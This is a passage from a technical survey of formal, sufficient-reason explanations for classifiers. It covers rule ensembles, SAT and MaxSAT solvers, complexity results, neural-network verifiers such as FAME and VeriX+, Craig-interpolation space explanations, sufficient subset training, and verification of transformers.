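An organisation that hasn't yet chosen its model can make the search easier by choosing a *rule ensemble* instead of boosted trees, as Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2026) do in *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles*. A rule ensemble is a list of if-then rules that each add a weight to a class when their conditions hold. Every path through a tree is also such a rule, but the number of paths can grow exponentially with the depth of the tree, whereas the designer of a rule ensemble sets the maximum number of rules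 in advance.

On 21 tabular datasets, the boosted trees averaged 401 distinct paths and the rule ensembles averaged 130 rules. Their test accuracy was almost the same, at 93.3% and 93.1%. With the same kind of MaxSAT solver, finding a sufficient reason took an average of 0.72 seconds for the boosted trees and 0.09 seconds for the rule ensembles.

Hu and colleagues also simplify the solver's task by checking only whether a rival class's total can reach the predicted class's, instead of finding the largest possible lead. The deletion loop requires only this yes/no answer. A SAT solver can provide it, but its constraints on the totals need whole-number weights, so the researchers round each weight to one or two decimal places and multiply by 10 or 100. With one decimal place, the average time fell to 0.01 seconds and accuracy to 92.3%.

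The MNIST handwritten digits are a much harder test, because the deletion loop must check 784 pixels and compare the predicted digit with up to nine other digits each time. The models had between 10,000 and 20,000 paths or rules. Each row below gives the range across six or seven models, and the times are averages over the images that the solver finished within two hours.

| Model and weights | Solver | Average time per image | Test accuracy |
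|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, unrounded | MaxSAT | 2,853–5,183 s | 95.7–97.0% |
| Rules, unrounded | MaxSAT | 2,268–5,209 s | 95.0–95.8% |
| Rules, two decimals | SAT | 568–1,601 s | 95.0–95.9% |
| Boosted trees, one decimal | SAT | 39–354 s | 95.7–96.9% |
| Rules, one decimal | SAT | 13–33 s | 90.3–93.5% |

Rule ensembles rounded to one decimal place were the fastest, but they lost two to five percentage points of accuracy. Boosted trees rounded to one decimal place lost almost none, and their explanations became 14 to 78 times faster. So on these images, much of the improvement comes from rounding and the switch to SAT, and rounded boosted trees look like the better compromise. With two decimal places, the trees' constraints became so much larger that six of the seven models finished at most 21 of the 100 images.

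Rounding produces a new classifier, which may disagree with the original on some inputs. An explanation of the rounded model is exact only for that model, so a bank that uses this method should also use the rounded model to make its decisions.

Hu and colleagues compute ordinary sufficient reasons, not the largest boxes. The exact search for a box makes a similar check for counterexamples in every round, so a faster check should also speed up each round of that search, though it wouldn't reduce the number of rounds.

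## How hard is the search, and does it reach neural networks?

Solvers can explain many ensembles of trees and rules exactly, sometimes in well under a second. Neural networks are harder. Complexity theory explains part of the reason by classifying problems according to how the cost of solving them grows with the size of the input. These classes matter here:

- **Polynomial time:** the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Problems that need only *logarithmic space*, a tiny amount of working memory, belong to this class and are among its easiest.
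- **NP:** every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time.
- **co-NP:** every "no" answer has such a proof. If a condition isn't sufficient, for example, one counterexample proves it.
- **Σ₂ᴾ and Π₂ᴾ:** a "yes" answer (for Σ₂ᴾ) or a "no" answer (for Π₂ᴾ) has a short proof, but checking that proof is itself a co-NP problem.

A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most researchers believe that NP-complete and co-NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, and that complete problems for Σ₂ᴾ and Π₂ᴾ are harder still. In practice, a solver can answer an NP or co-NP question in one call but may need exponentially many calls for a Σ₂ᴾ or Π₂ᴾ question.

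### Checking a condition

Checking that a condition is sufficient, checking that it is maximal and finding the fewest features are separate tasks. Calautti and colleagues study the first two for classifiers with yes/no features. Their conditions can fix a feature's value or require two features to be equal or different. They cover three types of classifier. A *perceptron* adds up the weights of the true features and compares the total with a threshold. A *binary decision diagram* is a flowchart that tests one feature at a time and never tests the same feature twice on a path. A *multilayer network* passes its inputs through one or more layers of neurons.

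| Question | Perceptron | Decision diagram | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it sufficient? | logarithmic space | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
| Is it maximal by inclusion? | in co-NP | Π₂ᴾ-complete | Π₂ᴾ-complete |
| Is it maximal by number of inputs? | logarithmic space | in Π₂ᴾ | in Π₂ᴾ, NP-hard and co-NP-hard |

The exact complexity of maximality by number is still open for diagrams and networks. For diagrams, nobody has yet proved that it is hard.

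The search is easy for perceptrons because every feature has a known effect. Suppose a bank gives applicants 4 points for a stable job, 3 for good credit, 1 for a high income and 1 for owning a home, deducts 2 for debt, and approves anyone with at least 5 points. With nothing fixed, the lowest possible score is −2. Fixing the job raises the minimum to 2, and fixing good credit as well raises it to 5, so "stable job and good credit" is sufficient. Fixing the features with the biggest effects first always gives a sufficient condition that covers as many inputs as possible, in this case 8 of the 32. Equalities can't improve on this, because Calautti and colleagues prove that for any sufficient condition on a perceptron, some sufficient list of fixed values covers the same number of inputs.

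The hardness proof for multilayer networks uses *tautologies*, formulas that are true whatever values their variables take. Recognising a tautology is co-NP-complete. A network can reproduce any yes/no formula, because a few neurons can compute "and", "or" and "not". For example, if a and b are each 0 or 1, a neuron that outputs max(0, a + b − 1) computes "a and b". The empty condition, which every input satisfies, is sufficient for a positive output exactly when the formula is a tautology. A fast test of sufficiency that worked for every network would therefore also recognise tautologies quickly.

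Maximality by inclusion is harder because a larger condition could take many forms. Trying to drop each fixed value in turn would be enough if conditions could only fix values, but they can also equate features. For example, the condition "s = 0, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0" lies inside the larger condition "x₁ = s and x₂ = 0", which also admits inputs with s = 1, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. It also lies inside "x₁ = 0 and x₂ = s", which admits inputs with s = 1, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 instead. With n features x₁, …, xₙ, there are 2ⁿ ways to choose which to equate with s, and each resulting condition needs its own test of sufficiency. Calautti and colleagues use a condition of this form in their proof for networks.

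The result for decision diagrams is more surprising, since people usually consider them easy to interpret. When a condition only fixes feature values, checking it takes polynomial time, because a program can delete the branches that contradict those values and look for a remaining path to the wrong output.

Equalities make this hard by linking tests in different parts of a path. For example, the formula "x and not x" is never true. If each occurrence of x becomes a separate feature, the formula becomes "x₁ and not x₂", which is true for (1,0) and easy to draw as a diagram. But every input that satisfies x₁ = x₂ gets a 0. The same construction works for more complicated formulas. The equalities are then sufficient for a 0 exactly when the original formula can never be true, and deciding that is co-NP-complete. Fixed values are therefore the better choice for anyone who needs quick guarantees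 about a decision diagram.

### The fewest features, for one input or for all

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) compares two versions of the search for the fewest features. The local version looks for a smallest sufficient reason. The global version looks for the smallest set of features, listed without values, that determines the output for every input.

| Classifier | Check a set, local | Check a set, global | Fewest features, local | Fewest features, global |
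|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | polynomial | co-NP-complete | polynomial | co-NP-complete |
| Decision diagram | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial |
| Multilayer network | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | co-NP-complete |

For diagrams and networks, finding the fewest features is easier globally because there is only one minimal global set. Suppose that feature sets S and T each determine the output for every input, and that inputs x and z agree on all the features that S and T share. Let w be an input that copies x on S and z on T. The classifier gives x and w the same output because they agree on S, and it gives w and z the same output because they agree on T. The shared features are therefore enough, so S and T can both be minimal only if they are the same set. Deleting features one at a time, in any order, thus finds the smallest set with one check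 per feature.

Local explanations lack this property. Applicant A's {job, credit} and {income, no debt} are both sufficient but have no features in common. Bassan and colleagues prove that the number of smallest sufficient reasons for one input can grow roughly as 2ⁿ/√n.

Perceptrons reverse the pattern, because the global version requires finding out whether a feature could ever change the output. With a threshold of 20 and weights of 10, 10, 10 and 1, the last feature never matters, because the others can't add up to 19. It does matter with weights of 12, 7 and 1, because 12 and 7 add up to 19. Finding out whether some weights in a long, arbitrary list add up to a given target is a well-known hard problem.

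These results all describe the worst case, and solvers often do much better. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *EXPLAINER*, show that when fixed values are easy to check, as they are for decision trees, a program can find an optimal explanation with a polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver. Multilayer networks don't meet this condition, because a single check is co-NP-complete.

### What verifiers can prove about a network

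A neural-network *verifier* takes a network, a region of inputs and a claim about the outputs, and tries to prove the claim for the whole region or find a counterexample. One query can check whether a set of features is sufficient, but *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) points out that showing the set is minimal requires many queries.

The deletion loop needs one query per feature, or 784 for a small image of a handwritten digit. In *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues describe a binary search that tests features in blocks. It needs roughly k × log₂(m) queries for m features, where k is the size of the largest minimal explanation. For the digit image, that is about 290 queries if k = 30. If k = 200, it is about 1,900, more than the deletion loop needs, so the binary search saves queries only when explanations are short.

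Most verifier-based tools also restrict the guarantee to inputs close to the instance, as the distance-restricted explanations described earlier do. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, let each free pixel change by at most 0.05 on handwritten digits and 0.01 on traffic signs. (Pixel values in such tests usually run from 0 to 1.)

Their method frees many pixels at once. This is risky, because two pixels may each be harmless to free alone but flip the output when freed together. The program therefore calculates the most that freeing each pixel could help a rival class, and adds up these limits. Suppose a rival trails by at least 5 points and four pixels have limits of 1, 1.5, 2 and 2. Freeing the first three is safe, because their limits total 4.5. Freeing all four might not be, because the total is 6.5. The program frees as many pixels as it safely can, calculates tighter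 limits for the rest and repeats.

The limits are overestimates, so the result is always sufficient but may contain unnecessary pixels. A slower exact verifier can then remove them. The table compares this method with VeriX+, an earlier tool that uses exact checks throughout. Each cell shows the average number of pixels in an explanation and the average time.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME, limits only | FAME, then exact checks |
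|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 / 13.9 s | 225 / 8.8 s | 224 / 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 / 56.7 s | 122 / 5.6 s | 114 / 33.8 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 / 56.2 s | 333 / 5.3 s | 333 / 9.3 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 / 185 s | 322 / 7.4 s | 322 / 138 s |

FAME was faster for all four networks and gave smaller explanations for three. Boumazouza and colleagues also applied it to a small residual network for colour photographs, and believe the resulting explanations are the first formal ones for a network of that complexity.

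But an explanation with over 100 pixels is hard to read, and the guarantee covers only images almost identical to the original. If those pixels stay fixed, slight changes to the others won't change the prediction. Another image with the same pixels could look completely different elsewhere, so the guarantee doesn't establish that those pixels are enough to make an image a 7.

### Explanations that describe a region

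Another approach covers the whole input space but works only for small networks. Labbaf and colleagues use linear inequalities to describe regions called space explanations, and Kolárik and colleagues explain how a solver finds them. The solver first proves that three statements can't all be true: the input equals the instance, the network computes the function defined by its weights, and the output is a different class from the instance's. *Craig interpolation* then uses the proof to replace the statement about the input with a weaker one that still contradicts the other two. Every input that satisfies the weaker statement therefore gets the same class as the instance.

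One of their examples is a network with three inputs between 0 and 4 and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₃) and h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + x₂ − x₃).

It outputs class 1 when h₁ is at least 4h₂. The instance (1, 1, 3) belongs to class 1, and these descriptions all guarantee that class:

| Description | Share of the input space |
|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3 | 0% |
| x₁ ≥ 1 and x₃ ≥ 3 | 19% |
| x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4 | 50% |
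| 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 4x₂ | 91% |

The first three are from the paper, and the last is the whole of class 1, which we can work out by hand for a network this small. The inequality x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4 works because x₂ can't exceed 4, so h₂ must be 0. (The ranges could be wider. With x₁ at least 1, x₃ could start at 2.)

The user can choose among interpolation algorithms that produce weaker or stronger statements. Weaker statements describe larger regions, but on handwritten digits the larger regions produced fuzzier pictures, so Kolárik and colleagues suggest the stronger statements for images.

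Their example networks have only one hidden layer, with 50 neurons for 13 medical features and 200 neurons for 784 pixels. Their tool handles extra input features better than VeriX, the predecessor of VeriX+, but handles extra hidden layers worse. This is a serious drawback because most modern networks have many layers.

Choosing a different kind of network can make the search easier. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) studies networks that add up the outputs of smaller networks, each of which sees only a few features. When the features interact in a suitable pattern, the worst-case number of verifier queries falls from exponential to linear. The method still relies on verifiers, which, according to the paper, don't scale to state-of-the-art networks.

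### Training a network to choose its own subset

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, avoid the search by training the network to provide its own explanations. They also prove that, for networks with n features, the search is Σ₂ᴾ-hard even when the set only has to be within a factor slightly below √n of the smallest possible size.

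Their method, *sufficient subset training*, gives the network a second output, which assigns each feature a score between 0 and 1. The features that score at least 0.5 form the explanation. During training, each input passes through the network twice. The first pass produces a prediction and a subset. The second keeps the values in the subset, changes the others and predicts again. The training process minimises

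L = L_pred + λ L_faith + ξ L_card.

L_pred penalises wrong predictions, and L_faith penalises a second prediction that differs from the first. L_card, the sum of the feature scores, keeps the subset small. Without it, the network could select every feature and always keep its prediction. The researchers set λ to 1 and tuned ξ.

To change the features outside the subset, the training program can search for small changes that flip the output, fill in random values, or use a fixed replacement such as black pixels. The table shows image results for the first method, which could change each pixel outside the subset by up to 0.12. Each cell gives the average share of pixels in the explanation, followed by *faithfulness*, the share of test images whose prediction stayed the same under an attack on the other pixels.

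| Method | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photos | ImageNet photos | Time per ImageNet photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 9.0% / 97.5% | 20.9% / 86.5% | 20.3% / 88.9% | 119 s |
| Sufficient input subsets | 2.4% / 98.1% | 0.9% / 84.6% | 0.15% / 77.3% | 262 s |
| Gradient search | 40.4% / 97.6% | 60.7% / 92.4% | 79.0% / 90.9% | 267 s |
| Sufficient subset training | 1.4% / 99.3% | 13.0% / 90.4% | 0.46% / 80.9% | 0.0001 s |

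The clearest advantage is speed, because the explanation comes with the prediction. However, training requires two passes, which at least doubles the computation. Accuracy fell by 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 4.7 on ImageNet, although it rose slightly on the digits.

The comparison of subset sizes is less convincing because the other methods explained ordinary networks, while the new method explained networks trained to resist small changes in the input. Such a network might keep its prediction with few or even no pixels fixed, so a small subset could reflect the network's general robustness more than the importance of the selected pixels.

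With random replacement values, the subsets on digits averaged 0.65% of the image, or about five pixels, yet 99.1% of predictions stayed the same. Five pixels show very little of a digit's shape. Because the same network selects the pixels and classifies the altered image, it may have learned to signal the digit through its choice of pixels. With black replacements, the subsets averaged 23.7% of the image.

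The researchers also trained versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, on two tasks. On film reviews, when a placeholder replaced the words outside the subset, the new method's results were similar to those of sufficient input subsets. Its faithfulness was 98.1% with 29% of the text, compared with 97.9% with 23%. The other task was to judge how two sentences relate logically. Faithfulness there was 95.9% for the new method and 49.3% for sufficient input subsets, though the new explanations kept 39% of the text instead of 13%. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on both tasks.

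None of these figures proves that a subset is sufficient. Training reduces the average loss, so the subset for a particular input may still be insufficient. On ImageNet, the attack found counterexamples to about one explanation in five, but an attack can miss counterexamples that a verifier would find. Replacing the features outside the subset with random values tests only a sample of the possible inputs, and using a fixed replacement tests only one.

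Training could still supply candidates. A verifier needs only one query to check a learned subset, so a bank with a small network could train it this way and give applicants only the explanations that pass. For larger networks, where the query doesn't finish, the explanation remains a good guess.

### Transformers and language classifiers

BERT is a *transformer*, the type of network behind today's large language models. Existing proofs about transformers cover much narrower claims than "these words guarantee this label".

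*BernBRS* (2026) includes a test on TinyBERT, a compact version of BERT. The test fixes every word in a sentence except one, which the model represents with 312 numbers, and lets each number change by up to one standard deviation. The method proved that the label stayed the same throughout this region for 6,320 words, and left one word undecided.

Those proofs concern a "student" network that appears to stand in for part of the transformer, so they apply to TinyBERT only as far as the two agree. The region is a box around the numbers for one word. Another word from the dictionary may lie outside that box, and then the proof doesn't cover swapping it in. Since the explanation fixes all the other words, it is almost as long as the sentence.

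*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses solvers to check claims about small *circuits*, parts of a transformer that carry out a particular task. A solver can prove, for example, that a circuit makes the same decisions as a simple reference program on every input in a stated set. The paper explicitly doesn't aim to verify arbitrary language models end to end.

We have found no proof so far that a short list of words is sufficient for a full-size language model's output. At that scale, a developer can report how often the output stayed the same in tests, and should say how the tests changed the other words. If a review's label stays the same when the other words are hidden, a different change to those words might still alter it.

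Faster verifiers wouldn't remove every obstacle either, because a text can be part of a longer one with a different label. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* gives the example of a classifier that labels a string with its most common character. It labels "aab" as "a" but "aabbb" as "b", so a sufficient explanation for this classifier must also limit the string's length.
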